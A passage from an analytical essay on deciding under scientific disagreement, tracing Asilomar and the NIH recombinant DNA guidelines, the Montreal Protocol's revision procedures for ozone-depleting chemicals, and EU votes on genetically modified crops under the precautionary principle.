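The ranking rested partly on guesswork. Mammalian DNA, for example, ranked as riskier than fish DNA because it seemed more likely to contain a virus that could infect people.

Containment was partly physical, using cabinets, filters and air locks. At the meeting, the biologist Sydney Brenner championed a newer idea, biological containment. Scientists would use bacteria and carrier DNA altered so that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. If somebody spilled a culture or carried it out on a sleeve, the bacteria should die.

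A hypothetical calculation shows why containment helped. Suppose one biologist thinks an escaped organism has a 1 in 10 chance of doing serious harm, and another thinks it has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If containment cuts the chance of a living escape to one in a million, their estimates of the overall risk fall to 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10 billion. Their estimates still differ by a factor of a thousand, but both may be willing to let the experiment go ahead. The less worried biologist also has a promise that the rules will be loosened if the evidence supports her.

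This is another form of the staged release in the earlier example, and it too fails if the containment fails. The organizers expected crippled hosts to improve safety "by many orders of magnitude", but wrote that little was known about how laboratory strains survived outside the laboratory. They therefore told scientists to test the hosts before relying on them.

Scientists could not measure the hazards without doing some of the experiments, so a strict ban would have stopped them from finding out whether it was necessary. *Trust in Science*, an analysis written during the later debate over editing human embryos, presents containment as an answer to this problem. A strict maximin rule would have kept the ban. The Asilomar scientists instead used the worst case to choose the precautions, and forbade experiments only where they thought the precautions would fail.

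### How the moratorium forced a decision

At Asilomar the moratorium would continue by default if the scientists did not agree, so delay did not suit most of them, who wanted to get back to their experiments. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told them on the first morning that if they could not agree there was nobody else to turn to. On the third evening a panel of lawyers suggested that others could step in. They described lawsuits over injured workers, and one said that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started.

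The organizers spent that night drafting. Berg had to finish by noon the next day and hoped to avoid a series of votes, but Brenner proposed a show of hands on a simple statement that the pause was over and work should proceed with safeguards. Nearly everyone agreed. The participants then argued over details until the lunch bell rang, when Berg called a vote on the whole provisional statement. Only four or five people opposed it, including Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had feared that such recommendations would become law. Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator, objected that he had not seen the final wording.

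Under a consensus rule, any of them could have blocked the statement, but Berg needed only broad support. Lewis's minority report had more influence than one signature would suggest, since the final statement came close to what he had asked for. It put most work with animal viruses in moderate containment and required weakened hosts.

How much pressure the default created depended on who attended. Berg had chosen the guests, nearly all of them from the field. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter asking that the moratorium continue until the public had a say. Its members could accept the default, so the meeting's deadline put no pressure on them. The conference never formally discussed their letter.

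### Rules that were hard to revise

The day after the conference closed, an NIH advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The committee then spent most of 1975 writing fuller guidelines. Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing, which many scientists resented, and issued the guidelines in June 1976.

The National Institutes of Health guidelines kept the Asilomar design but made it more exact. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes their two scales, physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12, to EK3. For the upper two levels,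 scientists modified the strain, for example so that it needed nutrients scarce in nature and was sensitive to sunlight and bile. They also had to submit data on its survival. The guidelines assigned each kind of experiment a level on both scales.

The promised revision went badly at first. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson admits that within six months the guidelines clearly needed changing, but that the NIH had included no mechanism for changing them. They barely changed for two and a half years. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserted DNA could not make it cause disease. The relaxed rules took effect eighteen months later, in January 1979, after two public hearings, two published drafts and 170 letters of comment on the second draft.

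The rules had become the default, so delay now favoured people who wanted strict limits. Fredrickson noticed that opponents of the research focused more on the process for changing the guidelines than on their content. But the long process may have helped. He thought it left even the fiercest critics unable to complain that nobody had consulted the public, and by then Congress had lost its enthusiasm for passing a law. Members had introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

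The 1979 rules lowered containment for many experiments and exempted the safest ones. They also fixed the main defect by letting anyone propose a change, which the NIH would publish for comment at least 30 days before a public meeting of its advisory committee. The committee would then vote, and an official would decide. From then until 1982, the NIH revised the guidelines about every three months. One of these revisions, in January 1980, relaxed physical containment for some experiments with K-12. The Congressional Research Service (1982) estimated that about 80% of all studies used that strain.

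### The evidence for relaxing them

The Falmouth finding drew partly on earlier knowledge. Anderson and a colleague had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass its DNA to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb it. Fredrickson also regretted that the molecular biologists had not brought in more experts on infection, who would have known how hard it is to make a weak laboratory strain cause an epidemic.

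The NIH also tested a bad case directly, using polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. In one set of tests, reported in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) gave animals the virus's bare DNA. When injected into mice, the DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at causing infection than whole virus particles, though a thousandth of a microgram or less could still infect a mouse. Animals that ate microgram quantities did not become infected. The results were therefore more reassuring about accidental swallowing than about a cut from a broken flask.

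The historian Susan Wright questioned how scientists had chosen the tests. The environmental magazine Grist quotes from the transcript of a planning meeting where one participant said that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but was politically the wrong direction. Another called the matter "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also reports that the weakened bacteria gave some test animals tumours and that no major journal published this result. The published tests with bare DNA can't show whether the bacteria caused tumours.

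If Wright's account of the choice of tests is correct, the tests supported relaxing the rules for K-12 much better than for other hosts. Experience supplied better evidence about the safety of ordinary laboratory work. Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. That record can't show how much of the safety came from the precautions.

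### The Cambridge lay board

In 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and its biologists disagreed about whether it was safe. Alfred Vellucci, the city's mayor, learned of the dispute from a newspaper. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Vellucci recast a question of national research policy as one of local public health. At the hearings he asked why scientists would put such a laboratory in one of the country's most crowded cities, and whether its waste would end up in the sewers.

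The city council halted research at the two highest containment levels and appointed a board of residents to assess the danger. The members included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a physician. Talbot writes that none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. But one member, the scholar Sheldon Krimsky, was familiar with the politics through his ties to Science for the People.

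The board met in public twice a week through the autumn and heard more than 75 hours of testimony. Researchers explained their experiments, and on other evenings scientists debated rival safety proposals. The Cambridge residents had months to question the experts, unlike a layperson who only watches two of them argue, and could borrow ideas from other reviews, including one from the University of Michigan. They also had their own default to worry about. Aidinoff and Kaiser note in *We've Been Here Before* that the city might have banned the research completely if the board had failed to produce acceptable rules.

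In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions. All P3 experiments would have to use at least an EK2 host, and laboratories would have to monitor their workers' health. The board also proposed regular inspections and a city committee to oversee the work. The council adopted the rules unanimously in February and prohibited P4 research.

Dalton's student newspaper article *DNA, Eventually* reported that the Harvard biologists George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board. Meselson's one reservation was that the P3 rules were strict enough for P4 work. Baltimore, however, complained to his university that the city forbade experiments that the NIH allowed. The board, like the experts at Asilomar, had probably asked for more caution than the hazard required.

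### Who decided, and what they left out

Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that experts who police themselves can never sustain public trust, and that Asilomar's fame hides how much of the governing happened later in places like Cambridge. The scientists at Asilomar had an obvious interest in resuming their work, but they had stopped voluntarily, and on present knowledge their limits were too tight for E. coli K-12. This defence relies partly on luck, because a group without infection specialists happened to exaggerate a danger. An equally narrow group could miss a danger in another technology.

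Their agenda was narrow too. The summary statement covers risks to laboratory workers, the public and other species, but not weapons or the ethics of altering living things. Governments were dealing with weapons separately through the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after the meeting, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. No similar forum dealt with the ethics, and even the Cambridge board considered the "philosophical issues" outside its task. Leaving both subjects out probably made agreement easier, since everyone at Asilomar wanted to prevent an epidemic and fewer would have agreed about redesigning organisms. It also postponed questions such as whether scientists should make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

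Scheffler's anniversary history gives some evidence against a reply participants could make, that admitting the public would have produced endless delay. Biogen, an early biotechnology company, considered sites near Boston in 1980 and chose Cambridge despite its strict rules, partly because the city had already been through its dispute over the research. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up after residents objected and moved to Cambridge in 1982. Both firms also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the rules don't fully explain their choice, but they didn't drive the industry away. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had rules of their own.

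The agreement about K-12 later grew into a much broader claim that scientists had found no unique risks in genetic engineering. In *Regulating Genetic Engineering* (2015), Andy Stirling, Dominic Glover and Erik Millstone deny that any such consensus exists. They cite a statement signed by more than 300 researchers, who held that the evidence on modified organisms was too sparse and contradictory to call them safe or unsafe. The signatures show that some researchers dissent, but not how many agree. Still, the Falmouth experts had examined one weakened strain in the laboratory, so a government can't use their finding to predict what a modified crop will do in a field.

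## The ozone layer, 1974–1992: a treaty designed to be revised

The NIH issued its 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA without a procedure for changing them, and relaxing them took two and a half years. A decade later, governments negotiating over the ozone layer disagreed at least as much about the danger, but their treaty included a procedure for revising it.

The ozone layer is a region of the stratosphere where ozone, a form of oxygen, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying this ozone. Manufacturers had used CFCs since the 1930s, in refrigerators and later in spray cans. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains that CFCs circulate near the ground for decades without reacting, but once they drift high enough, ultraviolet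 light splits them and frees chlorine. The chlorine breaks up an ozone molecule and comes out unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of molecules. According to *The Hole Story* (1992), an account in Reason magazine, Rowland and Molina predicted that rising levels of CFCs could remove 7% to 13% of the ozone over the next century.

### Estimates that rose and fell

The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, estimated the eventual ozone loss four times in eight years. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports its estimates as 7.5% in 1976 and 16.5% in 1979, with half of that loss expected within 30 years. A timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology gives 5–9% for 1982 and 2–4% for 1984. The estimates changed largely because laboratories kept re-measuring how fast the relevant reactions ran, and one corrected speed could change the result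 for the whole atmosphere.

The Academy predicted in 1982 that each 1% loss of ozone would cause another 12,000 to 30,000 cases of skin cancer (Los Angeles Times, 1986). If the harm grows in proportion to the loss, the 1979 estimate implied roughly 200,000 to 500,000 extra cases, and the 1984 estimate 24,000 to 120,000.

Reason reports that in 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might increase. This need not contradict the 2–4% loss. A calculation can show a loss from CFCs alone but a small gain when it includes rising carbon dioxide and methane, which tend to increase ozone.

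People who wanted to delay controls could make an honest and reasonable case from the published numbers alone. In five years the official estimate had fallen by at least three-quarters, and it might fall again. A British government report had already said such estimates were of doubtful significance. But the estimate had doubled before it fell, so it could also rise again, and nobody could recover the CFCs that factories and households released in the meantime.

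CFCs were legal by default, so waiting meant releasing more of them. The United States banned them as propellants in spray cans in 1978, when the official estimate of ozone loss was 7.5%, and kept the ban when the estimate dropped. But *Ozone Layer Depletion*, an encyclopedia article, notes that companies went on using CFCs in insulation, refrigerators, air conditioners, solvents and foamed plastics.

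### What scientists agreed on when governments signed

| Date | Science | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | |
| 1976 | Academy estimates a 7.5% loss | |
| 1978 | | US bans CFCs in spray cans |
| 1979 | Academy estimates 16.5% | |
| 1982 | Academy estimates 5–9% | |
| February 1984 | Academy estimates 2–4% | |
| October 1984 | British team detects a 40% loss over Antarctica | |
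| March 1985 | | Vienna Convention, without controls |
| May 1985 | British team publishes its finding | |
| August 1985 | NASA satellite images confirm the hole | |
| September 1987 | Aircraft measure the chemistry inside the hole | Montreal Protocol |
| March 1988 | International panel blames mainly CFCs | |

In the Vienna Convention, governments promised to do research and exchange information. They could not agree on controls, partly because the science was uncertain and partly because each side favored the measure that would cost it least. The United States and its allies, most of which had already banned CFC spray cans, wanted other countries to do the same. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which it already had.

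By then Joe Farman's team at the British Antarctic Survey had measured the ozone loss over Antarctica but not published it. The loss was so large that they at first suspected their instruments. Their paper came out two months after the convention.

No model had predicted the hole. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, and before 1979 they had never recorded fewer than 220. NASA gives the lowest reading over Antarctica as 194 in 1979, 173 in 1982, 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985. The Academy's estimates were becoming more reassuring while the hole was deepening. The Academy was forecasting an eventual worldwide loss, whereas the hole appeared over one continent each spring, but a delegate who took the 1984 estimate as a sign that the danger was passing would have been misled.

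About two dozen governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* on 16 September 1987. By then, atmospheric scientists broadly agreed that CFCs reached the stratosphere and released chlorine there, and that the chlorine destroyed ozone. Nobody seriously disputed that the Antarctic ozone hole was real. NOAA's *Model Predictions*, a chapter of a mid-1980s international assessment, names CFC-11 and CFC-12 as the main threats within their family of chemicals.

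Scientists did not yet agree on what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Some blamed chlorine, which they thought became far more destructive on the icy clouds of the polar winter. Others suspected a change in the winds, or nitrogen compounds produced by solar activity. They also disagreed about whether the ozone layer had begun to thin outside Antarctica and how much ozone the world would eventually lose.

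Evidence about the cause came almost immediately. On the day of the signing, a NASA research aircraft flew from southern Chile into the hole and recorded ozone dropping sharply as chlorine monoxide, a by-product of the destruction, rose. The scientists announced their first results two weeks later. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that chlorine from human sources was the main cause of the hole, and that ozone was also declining over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

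Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later said that the ozone hole had not influenced the talks, because nobody could say what it meant. The timing makes this hard to accept entirely. Two months before Farman's paper, governments had not agreed on any controls, and a little over two years after it they agreed to halve CFC use. Montreal is good evidence that governments can act before scientists agree on a cause, but much weaker evidence that they will do so without an alarming discovery.

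### The machinery for revision

The original treaty required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of the five main CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of those levels from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could wait ten years longer. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. A tonne of CFC-113, for example, counted as 0.8 tonnes. Because the limits applied to the weighted total, each country could begin with whichever cuts were cheapest.

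Under the *Montreal Protocol*, the cut to 50% would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the countries voting chose to stop it, and those countries also had to account for at least two-thirds of consumption. A CFC producer could therefore no longer keep its market by prolonging the argument, as it could before 1987.

The countries could also tighten the schedule. The text published by METI, Japan's trade ministry, sets out the notice period and the vote, and a note to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule on when a decision takes effect. Together with the treaty's article on assessments, they give this procedure:

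1. Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the costs. The countries use these reviews to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that.
2. The treaty's secretariat circulates any proposed change at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The countries make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote as a last resort.
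4. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

Under the 1987 rules, the two-thirds majority needed for a change also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, so a few heavy users could have blocked a change together. The London amendment of 1990, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced that condition with a requirement for a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. If 60 developing countries and 40 others vote, a proposal needs 67 votes, including at least 31 from the developing countries and 21 from the rest. Twenty industrialised countries could block it, but a single country could not, whereas in arms talks under a consensus rule it could.

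In practice the countries have adopted these adjustments by consensus, so the voting procedure has never decided one. It may still have worked, because a delegation that expects to be outvoted has more reason to bargain than one with a veto. The majority's power is limited, since a country that finds a decision intolerable can give notice and leave the treaty.

The procedure applies only to chemicals already on the treaty's lists. To add a new one, the countries have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only those that ratify it.

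### London and Copenhagen

Halving the use of CFCs would have slowed their build-up in the atmosphere without stopping it, because they last so long. Expert panels reported in 1989, as the treaty required, and could also draw on the new evidence about Antarctica. The countries met in London the following June and agreed to phase out the main CFCs. At Copenhagen in November 1992 they brought the final date forward by four years.

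| Agreement | Required cuts in the main CFCs, from 1986 levels | Complete phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | None |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994 | 1996 |

These dates are for industrialised countries. Under the original schedule, such a country could have consumed, in total, 5.75 times its 1986 amount over the ten years from 1996 to 2005. The London revision reduced this to 0.95 times, and the Copenhagen revision reduced it to zero, apart from small exemptions for essential uses.

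The London meeting also allows a fairly clean comparison of the two ways to change the treaty. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records that the faster cuts, adopted on 29 June 1990, took effect about eight months later, on 7 March 1991. At the same meeting, the countries adopted an amendment that added other chemicals, including the solvent carbon tetrachloride, and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. The amendment needed ratifications and did not enter into force until August 1992. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes that the Copenhagen adjustments again bound every party. They took effect the following September.

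### Was this an easy case?

Sarewitz treats the ozone layer as an exception, partly because industry had found substitutes for CFCs. The 1989 assessment drew on a study of these substitutes sponsored by fifteen CFC producers from around the world. The industry was also small enough to bargain with. Its largest producer, the American company DuPont, opposed regulation for years before supporting international limits in 1986. In March 1988, days after the international panel reported on the cause of the ozone hole, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

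Defenders of the treaty reply that it helped create these favourable conditions. CFCs were cheap and worked well, so a company that developed a more expensive substitute would have had few customers while CFCs remained legal. DuPont had scaled back its search for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation began to look unlikely. Once governments had signed, every producer knew that its CFC market would shrink and that its competitors faced the same limits.

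The dates support this reply. The producers' study took place in 1989, when more than 50 scientists were still examining whether the substitutes were safe for the environment. Governments had therefore committed to halving CFC use about two years before anyone finished checking what would replace them. But chemists already had promising candidates in 1987, spray cans could use other propellants, and people who bought refrigerators didn't care which gas kept their food cold. A deadline can speed up a search that has good leads, but it may do nothing where there are none, or where users want the same feature that makes a technology dangerous.

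Negotiators also had unusually good data, because satellites measured the ozone hole every year. At each round, they could see whether the damage was getting worse. A clause requiring regular reviews would be less useful for a technology whose harm nobody can measure until it is too late.

Hydrofluorocarbons, which were among the substitutes, do not deplete the ozone layer but do trap heat, so in 2016 the countries amended the treaty to reduce them as well. The WMO, the UN's weather agency, reports that 164 parties have ratified the amendment and expects it to prevent up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

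### The ozone layer now

The latest full UN assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stayed in place. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

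The hole still varies a lot with the weather. In 2025 it was the fifth smallest since 1992, but in 2026 an unusually strong ring of polar winds helped make it the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles. The atmospheric scientist Paul Newman estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000 (quoted in The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

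A more lasting problem is that the treaty's controls exempt ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products. Experts assumed that only about 0.5% would leak and that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* which found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% leaks. At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. The exemption is part of the treaty's definition of production, so removing it would probably require an amendment, which would bind only the countries that ratified it.

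## Genetically modified crops in the European Union: precaution and votes without a majority

In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Under the precautionary principle, this approach becomes a general rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against a serious possible harm. German lawmakers applied the idea in the 1970s by restricting substances they suspected of damaging forests. The European Union later made it a basis of its environmental policy, and its law on genetically modified crops also follows it. Under that law, national governments have voted on modified crops for more than twenty years but have hardly ever accepted or rejected one.

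### Three versions of the principle

People who invoke the principle can mean different things by it. Governments adopted the best-known version at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Environmentalists, scientists and lawyers wrote a much stronger one in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. In 2000 the European Commission, the Union's executive, published a paper explaining how it would apply the principle.

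| Version | When it applies | What it requires | Who must supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | There is a threat of serious or irreversible damage | Governments may not postpone cost-effective measures just because certainty is lacking | Not stated; usually whoever wants the measure |
| Wingspread statement, 1998 | An activity threatens health or the environment | Precautionary measures, even if cause and effect are partly unproven | Whoever proposes the activity |
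| European Commission, 2000 | A preliminary scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern | Proportionate measures, after weighing costs and benefits, with a review as evidence improves | The applicant, where the law requires approval before sale; otherwise case by case |

Suppose the regulator with the soil bacterium followed each version in turn. The Rio wording would stop her from citing the experts' disagreement as her reason for doing nothing, but she could still allow a full release if she thought restrictions would cost too much. Under the Wingspread wording, the company would have to satisfy her that the bacterium was safe, and the worried group's 10% would probably keep it off the market. The Commission's version fits a staged release with a date for reviewing it.

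### Does the strong version forbid everything?

Most critics target strong versions like Wingspread's. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version gives no guidance, because it forbids every option, including inaction. Banning an insect-resistant crop may lead farmers to spray more insecticide, and banning a higher-yielding crop may leave people hungrier. If an unproven threat is enough to block a crop, then these risks should be enough to block the ban. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they feel losses more keenly than missed gains and tend to trust nature more than industry. He considers the weak version sensible but close to a truism.

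A defender of the precautionary principle can answer that it applies to new activities, so the status quo is the baseline. The principle can then guide decisions again, but this reading assumes that existing dangers matter less than new ones, and that assumption needs justification.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives a better reply. He accepts that maximin, the worst-case rule, is far too cautious for general use. Following John Rawls, he limits it to cases that meet three conditions: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could lead to an outcome they cannot accept. He adds that the threats must be realistic, so invented catastrophes don't count. The rule can't justify a ban that might itself cause a famine, because the ban's own worst case is unacceptable.

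Modified crops seem to meet these conditions only in part. European shoppers lose little if supermarkets don't stock modified food, but livestock farmers would lose a great deal without modified feed. According to the European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015), the Union imported over 60% of its plant protein in 2013, mainly soya, and 90% of the imports came from countries where about 90% of soybean land was under modified varieties. It is also hard to see how one more variety of imported soya could cause a catastrophe. So although Gardiner's version is coherent, it probably would not have justified most of the votes European governments cast against modified food and feed. Experts who disagree about a technology are also likely to disagree about whether its worst outcome is realistic, so applying his conditions may only change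 what they argue about.

### Precaution as a rule for belief

Another philosopher, Martin Peterson, doubts that the precautionary principle can be rescued as a decision rule. In 2006 he published a proof that no version of it can be reasonably applied to choices that may be fatal. Roughly, if a rule always requires the option with the smaller chance of death, it forbids taking a tiny extra risk for a large benefit, as people do when they drive to work.

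Peterson would keep precaution as a rule about what to believe. Part of this rule is what he calls the ecumenical principle, under which a decision-maker should consider every expert view, not only the views of the most prominent experts. She must believe what all the experts believe, may believe what at least some believe, and must not believe what none believes. Peterson opposes averaging the experts' probabilities because the result would look more precise than the evidence behind it.

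A 2021 reply in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis* agrees that every expert should count, but objects that Peterson's permission to believe what some experts believe would let a minister side with the famous experts and ignore the rest, which the ecumenical principle was meant to prevent. The reply proposes that she instead combine the experts' probabilities by keeping the lowest and highest that her evidence supports, rather than averaging them. Suppose one doctor gives a treatment a 0.3 chance of working and another gives it 0.9. The average, 0.6, suggests that the treatment will probably work and hides how far apart the doctors are, so the decision-maker should keep both figures. Likewise, the regulator would record both 0.1% and 10% as the chance of disaster, rather than the average of 5.05%.

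This is a more honest report of what experts think, but she still has to choose. The reply does not settle how, but it mentions two possible rules. One is to pick the option whose lowest expected value is highest. For the bacterium, the lowest values are −91 for a full release, −4.6 for a staged release and 0 for a ban, so she would ban it. The other is to accept an option only if it is best under every expert's probabilities. A full release is best under the calm group's probabilities and a ban is best under the worried group's, so no option qualifies and the default takes effect.

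Counting every view also makes it important who qualifies as an expert. If the tobacco companies could add one scientist to the panel, they could widen the range of views as much as they liked.

### Approvals stop, 1998–2004

European governments once agreed about a modified crop. In 1998 their representatives approved MON 810, a maize that makes its own insecticide against stem-boring caterpillars, with ten of the fifteen member states voting in favour, one voting against and four abstaining.

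Later that year approvals stopped, although no law required this. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the Union had rules for labelling and tracing modified products. Together they had enough votes to deny any crop the majority it needed. Applications remained undecided, and the crops stayed off the market.

The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all exported modified crops, took the matter to the World Trade Organization in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the Union had operated a general halt to approvals from June 1999 to August 2003, when the period under review ended, and that this had caused "undue delay". It found such delay in 24 of the 27 applications it examined. It also ruled against national bans in six countries because the governments had not based them on risk assessments. The panel did not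 decide whether modified crops were safe.

The Union had defended its delay by arguing that the science was complex and still developing. The panel accepted that thin evidence might justify refusing a crop or approving it with conditions, but not putting off the decision. This also seems right as a reading of precaution, because the Rio wording was supposed to stop governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for delay.

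The halt ended before the panel ruled. In 2004 ministers split six to six, with three abstentions, over whether to approve a maize called Bt11. The Commission then approved it on its own authority, and it approved most later food and feed products the same way.

### From application to decision

The Union had meanwhile rewritten its rules. A product may not go on sale without approval, so the burden of proof falls on the company. LSE's *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement* (2017) and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) describe the procedure:

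1. The company applies, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the Union's scientific agency for food, gives an opinion on the risks to health and the environment.
2. The Commission drafts a decision, relying mainly on that opinion.
3. A committee of national officials votes on the draft. A qualified majority now needs 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the Union's population. If there is such a majority in favour, the Commission must adopt the draft. If there is one against, it cannot.
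4. If neither side has a qualified majority, the result is "no opinion", and the draft goes to an appeal committee of more senior national representatives, who vote under the same rule.
5. If they too reach no opinion, the Commission decides.

Until 2011 the Commission had to adopt its own draft after a deadlock. Now it may decide not to adopt the draft, but it must still rule on the application, because the company has a legal right to a decision within a reasonable time. The law lets the Commission weigh "other legitimate factors" besides safety, but it has never felt it could justify a Union-wide ban on those grounds when EFSA considered a product safe.

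The legal default therefore keeps a product off the market, but a deadlocked vote on food or feed usually leads to approval because opponents need a qualified majority to stop a draft.

The soybean MON 87705 went through the procedure again in 2026, after Bayer applied in March 2024 to renew its approval. According to the European Parliament (2026), EFSA gave a favourable opinion on 12 January 2026. The national officials reached no opinion on 27 April, and the Commission renewed the approval on 29 June. The European Parliament then objected by 466 votes to 175, but its objections to such decisions do not bind the Commission. In 2014, thirteen states had voted for the same soybean and ten against, which also produced no opinion.

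### Sixty-eight votes without a majority

The European Commission has published the tallies of 68 votes on genetically modified crops by ministers or the appeal committee between 2004 and early 2015, 66 on food and feed and two on cultivation. All 68 ended in "no opinion". Across all subjects, only 36 of the 1,726 opinions that EU committees delivered in 2015, about 2%, were "no opinion".

| Year | Product and use | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
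|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | MON 810 maize, cultivation | 10 | 1 | 4 | Approved |
| 2007 | Amflora potato, cultivation | 10 | 11 | 6 | No opinion |
| 2011 | 1507 maize, food and feed | 17 | 9 | 1 | No opinion |
| 2014 | 1507 maize, cultivation | 5 | 19 | 4 | No opinion |
| 2015 | MON 87769 soybean, food and feed | 11 | 13 | 4 | No opinion |

The high threshold explains a good deal of this. In 45 of the 66 votes on food and feed, more states voted for the product than against it, so a simple majority of states would have approved most of them. (Governments might of course have voted differently if their votes had been more likely to decide something.)

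Abstentions also mattered in the 2011 vote, because the maize would have been approved if the only country that abstained had voted yes. At the time, each country's number of votes depended on its size, and approval needed 255 out of 345. The maize got 251, and the abstaining country had 10.

A government that abstains can avoid offending either its voters or its farmers and leave the Commission to take the blame. In 2016 Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, complained about a similar deadlock over the weedkiller glyphosate. He said that when countries could not decide, the law forced the Commission to decide for them, and "that is not democracy". The following year the Commission proposed to exclude abstaining and absent countries from the count in the appeal committee and to publish how each country had voted there.

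Leaving out abstentions and absences, as proposed, would not by itself have produced a qualified majority in any of the eight votes from 2014 and 2015 for which the Commission's figures show the share of the population on each side. The 2015 soybean vote is an extreme case. Even if all four abstaining countries had backed the soybean, its supporters would have had 15 states when they needed 16. If all four had opposed it, the opponents would have had 17 states but only 61% of the population. The proposal later stalled, so nobody found out whether publicity would have changed how governments voted.

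### Letting countries opt out

Cultivation took a different course from food and feed. Between 1990 and 2015 the Union approved only three modified crops for growing, and by 2015 only MON 810 still had approval. Nine countries had used emergency clauses to ban even that one, though the law allowed such bans only when there was scientific evidence of a serious risk.

In 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on an application to grow the 1507 maize. When ministers voted on it in February 2014, nineteen countries opposed it, but they fell short of a qualified majority. The rules therefore allowed the Commission to approve the maize, but it did not. CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* reports two further votes with no majority either way, and ten years after the court's ruling farmers still could not grow the maize.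 The duty to decide within a reasonable time evidently has limits when most governments oppose a crop.

A directive adopted in March 2015 let a country have its own territory left out of a crop's approval without having to win a vote. EFSA would still assess each crop for the whole Union. The country did not have to give reasons unless the company holding the approval objected. If the company objected, the country could still ban the crop on grounds such as land use or the effect on its farm economy, but not because of the health and environmental risks that EFSA had assessed.

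By that October's deadline, 17 of the 28 member states had asked for their whole territory to be left out. Belgium asked only for Wallonia, and the United Kingdom only for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The companies did not object, perhaps because they had little to lose. Farmers were growing MON 810 in only five countries, with 92% of it in Spain, and none of the five opted out. After years of failing to agree, each government could now have the policy it wanted on the maize.

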